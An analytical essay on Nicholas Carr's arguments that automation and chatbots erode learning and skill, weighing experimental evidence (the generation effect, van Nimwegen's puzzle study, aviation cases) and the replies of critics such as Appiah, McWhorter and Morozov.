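# Nicholas Carr on ChatGPT, Learning and the Offloading of Thought

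## Carr's account of automation and skill before ChatGPT

Nicholas Carr is an American writer on technology and culture. Three of his books are about how computers affect the people who use them: *The Shallows* (2010), on the internet and reading; *The Glass Cage* (2014), on automation; and *Superbloom* (2025), on social media. *The Shallows* was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. Carr told Kapur (2025), in *How Technologies Divide Us*, that the books all trace how industrial measures such as efficiency, speed and profit came to govern thinking, doing and communicating. Since late 2022, when ChatGPT made software that writes text on request widely available, he has applied the same argument to chatbots, most directly in the essay "The Myth of Automated Learning". He had worked out most of that argument a decade earlier, from studies of pilots, puzzle-solvers and accountants.

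In *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Carr (2008) reported that his concentration now drifted after two or three pages of a book, and that friends had noticed the same in themselves. He admitted that anecdotes prove little. He relied on a study of visitor logs at two research websites, which found that people skimmed a page or two and moved on. That describes how they read on those sites, but doesn't show whether they had lost the ability to read any other way. Carr's larger claim was that Google was applying Frederick Winslow Taylor's ethic to mental work. In the 1880s Taylor had timed the machinists at a Philadelphia steel plant, broken each job into small steps and prescribed one best method for it. Carr also wrote that readers should be skeptical of his skepticism. Socrates had feared that writing would ruin memory, and Carr thought he was right about the effect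 but shortsighted about the gains.

*The Shallows* grew out of that essay. *The Glass Cage* moved from reading to skilled work and is the book most relevant to chatbots.

### Some terms

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as remembering, calculating or composing, to something outside the head. A driver who follows spoken GPS directions has offloaded working out where she is. A paper map does part of that work too, but in Christianity Today's *The View from the Glass Cage*, Alan Jacobs reports Carr's view that reading a map teaches people to think about space, while following a voice does not. It therefore matters what a tool leaves the person to do.

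Automation complacency is the drop in attention that sets in when a machine seems to be doing the job reliably. In their review of the book for The New Atlantis, Evan Selinger and Jathan Sadowski retell Carr's example of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise ship whose GPS antenna failed in 1995. The ship drifted off course for more than thirty hours, despite clear signs of the fault, and ran onto a sandbar. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own senses and judgment. Carr's example is a radiologist who only glances at the parts of a mammogram that software hasn't highlighted as suspicious, and misses an early tumor there. Carr thinks both problems tend to get worse as the machine gets better, because people have less reason to check a reliable machine.

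Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would build or maintain it. Early spell checkers flagged a possible misspelling and left the writer to fix it, which was a small spelling lesson. Autocorrect fixes the word silently, so the writer learns nothing. Selinger and Sadowski add that their spelling has become worse when they write by hand.

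Carr relies heavily on the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. Someone who sees "hot" and has to come up with "cold" will remember "cold" better than someone who reads the pair.

### Whitehead's argument and Carr's answer

The view Carr opposes has a famous statement. In 1911 the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote that a civilization moves forward as more and more of its important operations become ones that people "can perform without thinking about them". People usually quote the line alone, and it then sounds like praise of thoughtlessness. But Whitehead went on to compare acts of thought to cavalry charges: an army has only so many, they need fresh horses, and a commander should save them for decisive moments. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET (the Institute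 for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) in June 2015, turned this into an argument with numbered steps. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Mental effort is finite, and effort spent on trivial matters leaves less for important ones.
2. It is good to have the time and ability to think the important thoughts.
3. So it would be good to spend less effort on trivial matters and more on important ones.
4. Automation reduces the effort that trivial matters take.
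5. So it would be good to automate more mental operations.

Danaher points out that the last step follows only if people will spend the saved effort on something better and machines will do only the trivial part. He reads Carr as doubting both assumptions.

In *The Glass Cage*, Carr describes a 1980s study in which Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre gave pagers to a hundred workers around Chicago and had them record what they were doing and how they felt at seven random moments a day for a week. People felt more fulfilled at work than at leisure, yet at work they wished they were doing something else. Carr concludes that we are bad judges of which efforts we would miss, and that we will hand over the rewarding ones along with the dull ones. But the study measured how people felt, not what they do with time a machine saves them. For that, Carr relies on the observation that most of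 us fritter away our free time.

In *All Can Be Lost*, a magazine essay that set out the book's case, Carr (2013) grants that history gives Whitehead plenty of support. But Whitehead wrote when machines did narrow, repetitive jobs such as weaving cloth or adding numbers. Software now observes, analyzes and judges, and it can leave the person typing in data and watching for failures. Carr attacks what automation researchers call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine replaces one part of a job and leaves the rest of the job and the worker unchanged.

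The positive half of Carr's case is that effort builds memory and skill, so a machine that removes the effort can weaken the very abilities it was supposed to free. Danaher calls this the degeneration argument:

1. It is good if people can think higher thoughts, with some depth and complexity of understanding.
2. To do that they have to engage their own minds and generate material from their own resources.
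3. Automation reduces the need to engage them, and so inhibits higher thought.
4. So automation is bad, because it reduces our ability to think higher thoughts.

Danaher accepted Carr's evidence, though he said he did not know the research literature well. He had looked up the studies Carr cites, found that they seemed to support Carr, and knew of none that contradicted him. One of his doubts was about how far the third premise reaches. Automation may damage only people's ability to do the task the machine takes over, which is no great loss if the task is a logic puzzle, and people may still be free for more important thoughts. Carr's argument needs the damage to extend beyond the task. One such claim in the book is a neuroscientist's fear that people who stop navigating for themselves will suffer general memory loss and earlier dementia, but that was a forecast.

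Danaher's other doubt concerns the first premise, that doing the thinking oneself is valuable. He finds it appealing but notices a paradox. Learning a skill is itself a kind of automation, because a task that once took conscious effort becomes automatic. In his first chapter, Carr recalls stalling a stick-shift Subaru all over town as a teenager, then changing gear without thinking about it after a week or two. If this kind of automation is good, it is unclear why automation outside the head should be worse. Some philosophers would say that a tool can be part of the mind.

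Carr's account suggests a reply to the paradox. In his view, an expert's quick reactions draw on organized knowledge built through long practice, and the expert still has that knowledge when the machine stops. The doubt about spillover is harder for him to answer, and the experiments he cites don't settle it.

### The experiments

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, tested the common belief that people learn better by doing. People who can produce any word they like will pick words that suit them, which would make the comparison with reading unfair, so the two psychologists fixed the answers in advance. Students who had to produce the answer got a rule, a cue word and the first letter of the answer. For example, given the rule "synonym" and a card reading "rapid-f", a student would say "fast". Students in the reading condition got a card reading "rapid-fast". Both groups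 said both words aloud.

In the first experiment, 24 students at the University of Toronto each went through 100 cards. Twelve generated the second word on each card and twelve read it, and all then picked out the words they had generated or read from sets of three. The generators recognized more words and were more confident in their choices. In four more experiments, with 72 students, the advantage remained when the same person did both tasks, when students were not warned of a test, and when they had to recall the words without a list to choose from. Across five rounds of the last experiment, students recalled an average of 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

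So the effect is robust, and in that last experiment it was fairly small. It concerns single words, tested in the same session. One detail bears on Danaher's doubt about spillover. In the third experiment the benefit fell only on the word the student produced. The cue word on the same card, which the student also had to read and use, gained nothing. (The fifth experiment, which tested recall, left this open.)

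Later work extended the effect to problem solving and conceptual understanding. The study Carr emphasizes most tests something closer to real skill. In 2005 the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen had two groups play a version of Missionaries and Cannibals, a puzzle about ferrying ten people across a river in a boat that holds three, without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. One group's software highlighted the permissible moves, while the other's offered no help. The assisted players were quicker at first, but the unassisted ones overtook them, planned better and made fewer mistakes. When both groups played again eight months later, those who had learned without help finished almost twice as fast.

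Carr's evidence from workplaces is weaker. Australian researchers tested accountants at three international firms, two of which used software that recommended the business risks to include in a client's audit file. Accountants at the third firm had to assess a list of possible risks and choose for themselves. They showed a significantly better understanding of risk. This fits Carr's account, but firms also differ in hiring and training, and a comparison of three firms can't separate those effects from the software's.

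### The Buffalo crash

Carr's most dramatic examples come from aviation. On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its stick shaker rattled the control column to warn that the plane was about to stall, or lose the lift that keeps it up. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain pulled the column back when he should have pushed it forward. The plane stalled and fell on a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Carr sees the crash as an example of what can happen when automation abruptly shuts off and someone who seldom uses the controls has to take over.

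The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, explained the accident differently. Its report, *Loss of Control on Approach*, gives the probable cause as the captain's wrong response to the stick shaker. It lists four contributing factors, none of which is automation: the crew failed to monitor airspeed, they broke the rule against casual conversation at critical stages of a flight, the captain managed the flight badly, and the airline had inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions.

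None of the NTSB's 46 detailed findings mentions the autopilot. Carr's essay quotes the finding that the captain's response "should have been automatic". Other findings complicate his account, including that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots and that their training had not fully prepared them for an unexpected stall. The NTSB also found that the captain had failed to lay "a good foundation" in controlling a plane by its instruments as a young pilot, and that nobody afterwards identified and properly dealt with this weakness.

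I expect a careful reader of those findings to side with Carr more on attention than on skill. The instruments showed the danger in time for the pilots to act, and neither reacted, which is at least consistent with complacency. But the autopilot can't have eroded the captain's foundational skills, because he never had them.

Carr has stronger evidence in the document that opens *The Glass Cage*. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page alert from the American aviation regulator, reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that continuous use of autopilots could weaken a pilot's ability to recover a plane quickly, and it urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. The European regulator, EASA (2013), likewise said that continuous use of automation does not help maintain manual flying skills. The American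 alert also says that automation has made flying safer, and Carr agrees.

### Handing control back

If people make poor monitors, one answer is to remove them, as the technology writer Kevin Kelly concluded about pilots. Carr replies that every machine eventually breaks down or encounters a situation its designers didn't foresee. He draws on a 1983 article by the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers who distrust human operators leave them little to do but watch a screen. People can't keep their attention on a steady display for much more than half an hour, and their skills decay without use. The operator then fails in an emergency, which seems to confirm the designers' distrust.

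Carr's remedy is to keep people actively involved in the work. Software can return control at frequent but irregular intervals to the operator, who then has to stay attentive. Designers can limit what they automate and build in routines that make users repeat the difficult parts. According to a review in boundary 2, Carr would have doctors make a decision first and then use software to critique it. He also admires good video games because they make players more skilled.

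Jacobs asks how far automation should be rolled back. Nobody wants an airliner's captain to fly by feel, as the first pilots did, and Carr gives no detailed answer. Carr himself raises a more serious obstacle, which is that practice takes time. Businesses would rarely accept the lost output, and individuals mostly choose the program that makes their work easier.

### Skills that nobody has learned yet

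Carr worried mostly that the pilots, radiologists and accountants in these cases would lose skills they already had. His example of Inuit hunters on the Arctic island of Igloolik also involves people who never develop the skill. For some 4,000 years, hunters there have found their way across ice and tundra by wind, snowdrifts, stars and the behavior of animals. Younger hunters took up GPS, and Carr reports that serious accidents followed. A hunter who never learned the old way of navigating is easily lost when the receiver fails, and he has less to pass on to his children.

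A student with a chatbot is a beginner, like the young hunter and van Nimwegen's assisted players. Danaher's point about spillover also applies differently to students. Even if the damage stays within the task, that task may be composing an argument or making sense of a hard text, which is a good part of what school is for. Carr's remedy also needs changing. Handing control back to a pilot works because the pilot once learned to fly, but someone who has had software write every essay has no such training to fall back on. That leaves the other half of Carr's proposal, software that makes its users do the difficult part themselves.

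## Carr's case against using chatbots to learn, write and think

Carr wrote little about ChatGPT in its first two years. *Articles*, a selection on his website, lists nothing for 2022 or 2023. His blog, Rough Type, had only a few posts in that time, on subjects such as Apple's headset and Elon Musk's treatment of Twitter. In his farewell post in October 2024, he called the blog "pretty much dormant in recent years". He then moved to a Substack newsletter, New Cartographies, and most of his writing on chatbots dates from that autumn or later.

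When Carr wrote about chatbots in education, students had been using them for more than two years. He applied an argument he had already developed about other machines. His 2013 magazine essay was mainly about pilots, but he also wrote in it that automation alters "how we act, how we learn, and what we know", a passage The New Atlantis quoted when the essay came out.

### The paper and the work

Carr published "The Myth of Automated Learning" on New Cartographies in 2025. The web designer Jim Nielsen (2025) copied out its main passages in a reading note of the same title. Carr thinks the worry about students using AI to cheat misses a bigger problem, which is that AI "discourages learning" and so leaves the students themselves cheated.

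He starts from what a writing assignment is for. Its value lies in the work: reading sources critically, putting evidence and ideas together, arriving at a thesis and an argument, and expressing them in coherent prose. The paper is what Carr calls a proxy. The instructor can't see the work, so she judges it by the paper, and once she has graded the paper and handed it back, the student can throw it away. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

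1. Students learn from the work of reading, synthesis and argument, and having a finished paper adds nothing.
2. Teachers can't observe that work, so they grade the paper and infer the work from it.
3. The inference is sound only if a student has to do the work to produce the paper.
4. A chatbot can produce the paper without the student doing the work.
5. So the grade no longer shows what the student has learned, and a student who uses a chatbot this way misses the learning.

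The conclusion about grades is hard to dispute. If a student can get a good paper without understanding the subject, a good paper isn't evidence of understanding. The conclusion about learning needs more support, because it depends on how much people learn from the effort itself. Carr overstates this when he writes that "unchallenged, the mind learns nothing". Even in Slamecka and Graf's recall test, students remembered most of the words they had only read, and someone who carefully reads a chatbot's history paper will learn some history from it. Carr needs only the weaker claim that she will learn much less than if she had written it, and that reading a finished argument won't teach her to build one.

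Carr also writes that a B student with AI can produce A work "while turning into a C student". The proxy argument alone doesn't explain the decline, since a student who skips the work might stay at the same level. She gets worse if her abilities decay from disuse, as Carr thinks pilots' do, or if she doesn't keep up as the course advances. For a beginner, falling behind seems more likely. Carr quotes a student who can't do ten seconds of an assignment without ChatGPT, knows that this means "learning NOTHING", and is too far behind to stop. The comment shows how a shortcut can become a necessity, though a single comment can't show how common this is.

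### One essay assignment

Suppose a history teacher asks for 1,500 words on why Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, and hands out six readings by historians. Some of them think the sugar colonies were declining and the trade was losing its value. Others think the trade was still profitable, and that a religious and popular campaign ended it.

A student working without AI reads both groups and finds that she can't agree with both. She has to compare their figures, decide which are better evidence and choose a thesis. She picks economic decline. Halfway through her draft, she notices that her best figures come from after 1807, so they can't explain the vote. She goes back to the readings and changes her mind. Her paper is clumsy where she revised it, and it gets a B. The teacher can tell that she has weighed conflicting evidence, and can show her where she did it badly.

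Her roommate pastes the question and the readings into a chatbot, which gives him a well-organized paper with a clear thesis. He gets an A. The teacher infers that he, too, can weigh conflicting evidence, but he can't. She can't correct his weaknesses because they don't appear in the paper. In the spring she assigns a longer project, assuming her students have this skill. He still doesn't have it, so he has more reason than before to use the chatbot.

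Many students will do something in between. The proxy argument counts heavily against some of these uses of a chatbot and hardly at all against others, depending on which parts of the work on Carr's list the student hands over. A student who asks for summaries of the six readings hands over the critical reading, and perhaps the discovery that the historians disagree. If he asks for an outline, he hands over the thesis. If he writes the whole draft himself and lets software fix the commas, he gives up very little. If he asks a chatbot to attack his finished draft, he has already done all the work himself, and the criticism may lead him to do more. This last use resembles Carr's earlier proposal for doctors.

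### Writing and speech

A student who lets a chatbot write her paper loses practice that she needs. Carr also objects to someone letting software polish a text to his mother, though that person probably doesn't lose any practice he needs.

Rough Type's *Large Language Manglers*, from September 2024, is about Rewrite, a tool Apple was preparing for its phones that puts a user's messages into a different style. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the "Professional" style on a note to her mother, "I'll be home tomorrow" became "I anticipate returning home tomorrow." Carr finds this silly, but he thinks years of autocorrect and autocomplete have prepared people for it, and that they have so many messages to write that they welcome the help. He expects software to write condolence messages and wedding vows next. He calls the result "ventriloquism in reverse", because the dummy now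 speaks through the person's mouth.

Part of the joke is that the software does its job badly, and software improves. Carr's more serious objection would apply even to a perfect message. In Christianity Today's *Nicholas Carr on AI Doctors and Internet Edgelords*, an interview with the magazine's editor Russell Moore, he asks why anyone would struggle over a toast for a child's wedding when a machine can quickly produce an adequate one. He answers that the machine takes away people's ability to make sense of the world and to express what they understand. This connects his case on speech with his case on learning, because a father who writes the toast himself has to work out what he thinks about his daughter, which he can avoid if he only approves a draft.

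Carr opened New Cartographies with "Dead Labor, Dead Speech", which borrows an idea from Karl Marx. Marx described capital as dead labor because workers use their living labor to make machines, which factories then use to make more goods. Carr applies this to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which companies train on large amounts of human writing. He calls human writing, art, photography and music "living speech", which the models use as raw material to produce "dead speech" in the same forms. He also uses Marx's image of the vampire, because the models could produce nothing without human culture.

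The analogy explains the dependence well but the loss less well, because a poet still has her poem after a company trains a model on it, while a worker can't get his hours back. Carr also makes a claim about users that the comparison with capital can't support. Nielsen, in *We’re All Content Creators for Machines*, quotes his view that a language model captures only meaning that someone can state explicitly, which makes it good at summary and mimicry. People who substitute its speech for their own, Carr writes, "also adopt its point of view" and come to want only the bare information. This is a psychological claim, and establishing it would take evidence about readers and writers.

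Carr doesn't expect dead speech to replace living speech everywhere. He thinks chatbots are unlikely ever to replicate some qualities of human speech, but he isn't confident that people value those qualities enough to turn down something quicker. In notes to a podcast recorded before *Superbloom* came out, the host of Keen On America says Carr sees something potentially "decadent" in outsourcing writing and thinking. The host also says Carr uses the term "mis-wanting" for people's failure to give up technologies they know are bad for them. Carr had drawn a similar conclusion about work from the Chicago pager study.

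"The Mechanization of Meaning" puts this in a longer history. As Nielsen summarizes it, Carr divides a media system into three jobs: creating messages, selecting which ones people see, and transmitting them. Machines took over transmission with the telegraph, the telephone and broadcasting. Editors still selected the messages until about 2006, when Facebook introduced its News Feed and let algorithms choose. With ChatGPT, machines began to create messages too. Carr told Kapur that people had always assumed nobody could automate human expression. He also said that media companies will gain even more power now that they can generate unlimited material to suit each person's desires.

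In the example of the history assignment, the roommate's chatbot wrote his sentences and also determined which historians to mention and how much weight to give them. He may not know that these choices had to be made.

### Summaries and originals

In *The algorithm isn't going to serve you this Nicholas Carr interview* (July 2026), Pullen asked Carr what readers would lose if an AI company reduced the interview to its important points. Carr described a cycle in which people who rely on AI summaries begin to believe that the originals aren't worth their time, lose some of their ability to engage with them, and so become more dependent on summaries. Eventually, he said, there is less reason to produce serious writing or music.

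This adds a mechanism to the argument about students. A student who gets summaries of all six readings will find the next long reading harder and be more tempted to get a summary of it. This cycle resembles the one Bainbridge described among operators of automated machinery.

But the cycle doesn't have to start. A good book review is a summary too, and it sends some readers to the book. Whether someone goes on to read the original probably depends on why they wanted it. A student with a deadline wants to be finished with the reading, so Carr's prediction is more plausible for her than for someone choosing a novel. Carr told Pullen that it was probably an exaggeration to say reading is going away, though he thinks the sustained reading of long texts is becoming rarer.

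### Memos, sermons and doctors

Carr says less about work than about school. In "Large Language Manglers" he lists corporate memos and government reports among the things people now write with ChatGPT. He also says a Methodist bishop told him that a colleague uses AI to help write sermons.

The proxy argument doesn't fully apply to these cases. A teacher needs a student's paper only as evidence, but a manager may need the memo itself. If a chatbot writes a good one in a minute, the company has what it wanted. The harm comes later, if the employee doesn't understand a problem they would have come to understand by writing about it. That is a risk with a memo recommending that the company close a factory, but not with a routine notice about parking. A sermon is closer to the student's paper, since a congregation might reasonably expect the preacher to have thought about the text.

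Carr makes his clearest concession about medicine. He told Christianity Today that algorithms can sometimes spot things in x-rays that human radiologists can't, and that patients need both the algorithm and "a deeply informed human doctor". He allows that chatbots may have a role in therapy too, so long as an experienced professional plays the central part. He fears that hospitals will look at what doctors cost, decide that the machine is good enough and get rid of the doctors.

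So for Carr the value of the tool depends on the skill of the person using it. A trained radiologist can question the algorithm's answer, although his example of the missed tumor shows that trained people don't always do so. A student is still learning how to question an answer, so she can't challenge the chatbot's account of 1807 in the same way. The concession also leaves a problem for hospitals that keep their doctors, because today's experienced radiologists learned to read x-rays by reading them. If trainees see the algorithm's answer first on every image, they may never become the deeply informed doctors Carr's arrangement requires.

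He is much less certain about AI's wider effects. "No one knows how AI is going to play out," he told Kapur in February 2025. He compared the moment to the late 1990s, when enthusiasm and speculation about the internet ended in the dot-com crash. The stories people told about the internet then turned out to be wrong, and its real power became clear only a few years later, with social media. He said current stories about AI might be wrong too. This uncertainty is consistent with his essay on learning, because a student who hands in a chatbot's paper has skipped the work however the technology develops.

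### Imagination and the Unique Games Conjecture

In "Against Compression", Carr suggests that AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence, really means "artificial generalizing intelligence". In the passages Nielsen quotes, he accepts that the term covers the ability to see common patterns in different things and derive general rules from them, but he thinks it leaves out whatever frees people from patterns and rules, including imagination, metaphor, critical thinking, contemplation and aesthetic perception. He writes that AI's designers have reduced intelligence to what their machines can do. Elsewhere he says that the machines can only identify patterns statistically.

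Mathematics has since provided a difficult case for this view. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The conjecture concerns optimization problems, such as dividing a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. It implies that for many such problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to do so would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other difficult problems. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

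The rules of logic determine only whether a mathematical construction works, not which one to try, so the proof still counts against Carr's view, though he could reply that mathematics is all rules. Human mathematicians work under the same rules, and people readily credit them with imagination when they invent something nobody had thought of. The proof doesn't show that a machine can contemplate a painting or appreciate a metaphor, so it doesn't refute those parts of Carr's list. But his general claim that machine intelligence leaves out imagination no longer holds up.

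Carr's argument about learning doesn't need the claim, because none of its five steps requires a chatbot's work to be unoriginal or second-rate. If the best living historian of abolition had secretly written the roommate's paper, it might have been brilliant, but the roommate would have learned no more about weighing evidence. Better software makes the problem Carr describes worse, because the paper is more likely to get an A, the student has less reason to check it, and doing the work himself looks like a bigger sacrifice.

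Carr loses an easy answer to a student who asks why she should learn to do something that a machine does better. If machines had no imagination, a teacher could tell her that she was preparing for the part they can't do. Without that answer, Carr can still say that machines fail and someone has to be able to judge what they produce, and that reading and writing are worth doing for their own sake. In *Writing, Friction, and Ghoulish AI*, his interview with Leake (2025), he worries that generative AI will undermine that intrinsic value, particularly in liberal arts education. A student who wants only the degree may not find the appeal to intrinsic value persuasive.

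## Where Carr's critics disagree

Few people who reject Carr's view of chatbots are responding to Carr himself. Those who compare ChatGPT to the calculator, play down the loss of skills or blame the schools are mostly responding to a general worry about AI that he shares with many teachers. The critics who name him wrote about *The Glass Cage*, years before ChatGPT, and objected mainly to his politics.

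### Old fears and new tools

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who turns down the gift of writing because he thinks it will make people forgetful and let them mistake the appearance of understanding for the real thing. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?* (*The Atlantic*, October 2025), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah grants that the king had a point. Poets stopped memorizing epics, and a reader can agree with a book without testing his understanding of it. But writing also made reliable history and science possible. Sailors later gave up reading the stars for the sextant, and engineers gave up the slide rule for the calculator. Each time, individuals lost a skill but overall performance improved. Appiah doesn't name Carr, and he has worries of his own about AI, but people usually cite this history to argue for worrying less.

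Researchers have studied the calculator more than any other example. *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) cites a magazine survey from the mid-1970s in which 72% of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh graders. Fifty years of research has mostly contradicted the opponents. *The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, reviews four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. On average, the effects on learning mathematics were small to moderate and largely positive, and there was no general loss of skill. Students who practiced with calculators and then took tests without them showed little gain and no loss.

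That result is awkward for Carr, because it shows people offloading mental work for years without the decline he would expect. The best reply is that a calculator leaves most of the thinking to students. Voinea and colleagues divide a task into framing the problem, working it out and interpreting the result. Friends who use a calculator to split a restaurant bill still have to know which numbers to add and why they should divide the total. The calculator only does the sums, while a chatbot can do all three parts.

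Kelly and Burkell find a closer parallel in navigation systems, which take over nearly the whole task. They cite a review that found that people who relied more on GPS knew their surroundings less well and rated their own sense of direction lower. Poor navigators also turn to GPS more, so the influence runs both ways. Children usually learn arithmetic before they use a calculator, but a new driver with GPS may never learn to navigate. In their view, generative AI goes further because it can take over critical and creative thinking, which schools exist partly to teach.

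The optimistic history also depends on there being harder work to move on to. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that earlier machines automated simpler mental work, and schools responded by teaching the kinds that machines couldn't do. In 574,740 student conversations with an AI assistant, students most often handed over creating (39.8%) and analyzing (30.2%). Those labels describe requests, and a student who asks for an analysis may go on to argue with it. Fan says nobody has yet shown an erosion of skill across the population. But schools can't count on there being a higher level of work that machines won't be able to do, now that an AI has proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

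Hua Hsu of *The New Yorker* offers a different defense, that most people would probably choose faster travel over a sharper memory, and that students who use AI may likewise be reaching their goal sooner. Leddy (2025), in *AI and college writing*, answers that AI only helps students produce something to hand in faster. One student Hsu interviewed had used a chatbot for two papers, which got an A-minus and a B-plus, and couldn't give the thesis of either.

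Carr has an answer to the argument that past inventions turned out well. In "Flame and Filament", which Nielsen excerpts, he writes that older generations die with the knowledge of what a technology destroyed, and so "progress covers its tracks". This is a fair warning against trusting our own satisfaction with a technology. But it would apply equally to an invention that did no harm, and the calculator research didn't rely on anyone's memory of how things used to be.

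### Which skills people can afford to lose

Carr tends to treat the disappearance of a skill as a loss. Appiah thinks the word "deskilling" covers very different things, most of which don't trouble him when he takes the long view.

| Kind of loss | Appiah's example | What people get in return |
|---|---|---|
| Obsolete crafts | Morse code | Nothing, but the telegraph lines have gone too |
| Drudgery | A neuroscientist's drafting of grant proposals | Time for research |
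| Democratizing | A Boston bakery that went over to touch screens | More kinds of people can do the job, for lower pay |
| Reskilling | Accountants who stopped adding up columns | Time for tax strategy and risk analysis |
| Erosive | A pilot who freezes when the autopilot fails | Nothing that makes up for it |
| Constitutive | Judgment, imagination, empathy | Nothing, and the loss changes who they are |

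Carr's examples mostly belong in the last two rows, but accountants appear on both sides. Spreadsheets took over their addition and left them to assess risk, while the audit software in Carr's example took over part of that assessment. Judging software's effect on a profession therefore requires knowing which part of the job it took over, not only that it saved people work.

Appiah also argues that a skill can be essential without everyone having it. The US Naval Academy, worried that an enemy might jam GPS, resumed teaching basic navigation by the stars, and a few competent sailors may be enough for a fleet. Doctors who use AI to find polyps may get slightly worse at finding them alone, but Appiah accepts this because doctors and AI find more together. This is a good answer to Carr where people work in teams. It doesn't help an Inuit hunter alone on the ice, or beginners much. "Collaboration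 presupposes competence," Appiah writes, and students haven't acquired it yet.

The linguist John McWhorter (2025), in *My Students Use AI. So What?*, is more optimistic about students, and doesn't mention Carr either. He will never again assign the classic five-paragraph essay on an abstract topic. He says sending students home to write one is like giving them fractions and pretending they won't use a calculator. He hated those essays as a student and thinks they kept him from discovering that he could love writing. He compares knowing grammar to growing your own food and tying a bow tie, skills people once needed. He also considers many grammar rules only fashion, such as the distinction between "which" and "that", which he says one grammarian made up. If AI handles this busywork, he suggests, students may have more time to think for themselves.

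McWhorter is closer to Carr than he sounds. He agrees that a paper written at home no longer shows what a student can do, and he still wants students to learn how to build an argument. He has them write in class by hand, or asks for a personal view that draws on class discussion. But he is willing to leave the wording to software, while Carr counts putting thought into coherent prose as part of the work of learning. McWhorter is surely right about "which" and "that", but when a student can't get a sentence to come out right, the cause is often a gap in her argument, and she may never notice it if software smooths the sentence.

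McWhorter's hope about the time saved is the same as Whitehead's and has the same weakness. Frederick Hess, in *Of AI and Our Desire to Believe the Kids are Alright*, recalls promises around 2012 that students with engaging problems to solve wouldn't want to play games on their classroom devices. Hess also objects to McWhorter's remark that students will let AI do the work in the real world anyway. He is happy for a student to use a calculator once she has mastered computation, but thinks skipping the foundations will hold her back for life.

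Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, raises an objection that applies to both Hess and Carr. He says that people who work with AI still learn, but learn different things, and that ranking what people learn by doing the work themselves above those things is a value judgment. He is right about that, but part of the dispute is factual, because a teacher can test whether a student who has become good at prompting can also tell strong evidence from weak.

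### Schools before ChatGPT

Dan Sarofian-Butin, an education professor, argues in Education Next's *AI Didn't Destroy Critical Thinking. We Did* that there was never a golden age of critical thinking for AI to ruin. He cites decades of national tests that found only a small share of American students proficient in reading and writing, and two scholars' conclusion from another test that college students were learning almost nothing. He says AI exposed how badly schools were teaching critical thinking.

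The Substack writer carlolc, in *No, AI won't deskill students*, blames grading that lets fluent, empty answers pass. Students have always copied, crammed, leaned on templates and given graders what they wanted. On this view, they are responding sensibly to what schools reward, and the harm comes when nothing shows a student that he needs a skill until it is too late to learn it. Clay Shirky, in *Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?*, describes a professor who reworded standard assignments so that AI would fail at them. His students complained that the work was too hard, and one asked for an extension because ChatGPT had been down on the due date.

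None of this contradicts Carr, who himself starts from the idea that a paper is a poor stand-in for the work behind it. Poor results before 2022 don't show that chatbots do no harm, since a low level of skill can fall further. Chatbots also made it easier to cheat the system. A student who crammed still had to read something, and one who used a template had to fill it in, but a student with a chatbot can skip all of the work and finish in a minute.

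The critics make a stronger case about the remedy. If grades reward the product, schools can change what they grade. Voinea and colleagues describe a version of the essay assignment in which students log how they chose their angle, check at least one claim or source, and explain their reasoning afterward in a discussion. Sarofian-Butin has his students use AI as a tutor and debating partner, and quotes one who felt the course taught them "how to think rather than what to think". That is encouraging, but a student's impression of a course doesn't measure what she learned. Handwritten exams, the simplest fix, leave out something Carr values, because a student who realizes halfway through a two-hour exam that her best figures may come from the wrong decade can't go back to the library to check them and reconsider her argument.

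Such assignments also take teachers' time. Voinea and colleagues say calculators magnified schools' existing strengths and weaknesses, and they expect well-funded schools to make better use of chatbots too.

### Morozov on time and money

Evgeny Morozov, a prominent critic of Silicon Valley, reviewed *The Glass Cage* for The Baffler in 2015. He accepts that too much automation can erode skills, but thinks Carr attributes people's reliance on it to confusion, infatuation or laziness and leaves out necessity. He argues that although anyone could in theory preserve her skills by giving up GPS, cooking elaborate meals and minding her children without apps, this is much easier for the rich. Someone who would like to cook but has no time gains nothing from a less intelligent microwave. Morozov thinks Carr's work implies that only the rich will get to cultivate their skills, but that Carr would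 rather moralize than say so.

Morozov also complains that Carr offers too narrow a choice. Carr compares driving a car with riding in a self-driving one, and Morozov asks why nobody mentions public transportation. Carr thinks people need challenging work to be happy, but Morozov replies that chess or a foreign language might do as well if people had more free time. Carr's remedy, software that leaves more for the user to do, depends on companies that Carr himself says care about money. Mattathias Schwartz made a related point in *Technology Review*, in a passage the blog Afflictor reproduced. He says Carr treats automation as a matter of unenlightened personal choices, but staying out of something like Facebook is hardly a free choice once most people have joined.

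Some of this criticism is unfair, since Carr had written that businesses would rarely accept losing output to practice. In *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics*, Carr agreed that the American debate lacks radical political views and would be better with them. He defended studying how tools shape a person's experience, and said Morozov had ignored the book's discussion of the politics of progress. He didn't answer the point about time and money.

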